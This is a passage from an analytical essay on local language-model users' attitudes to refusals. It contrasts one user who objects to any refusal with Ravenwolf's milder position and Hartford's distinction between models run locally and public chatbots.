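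Others wanted no refusals at all. WbjuSrceu, in *This model is not obedient enough, and there are still rejections*, complained of an "intellectual struggle" with the model and of big companies imposing their moral values. This user objects to the model judging requests at all, so better judgment about what is harmful would not satisfy them. Hartford is close to this position for models on one's own computer, but not for public chatbots.

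Ravenwolf's remarks support only the milder demand. Ravenwolf suggested Miqu 120B for precise work despite its censorship, so they probably didn't find every refusal intolerable. Their license statement sounds more radical, since in it they deny that anyone can restrict how people use a model. But someone could accept that and still prefer a model that won't explain how to make methamphetamine, and these remarks don't show whether Ravenwolf would.
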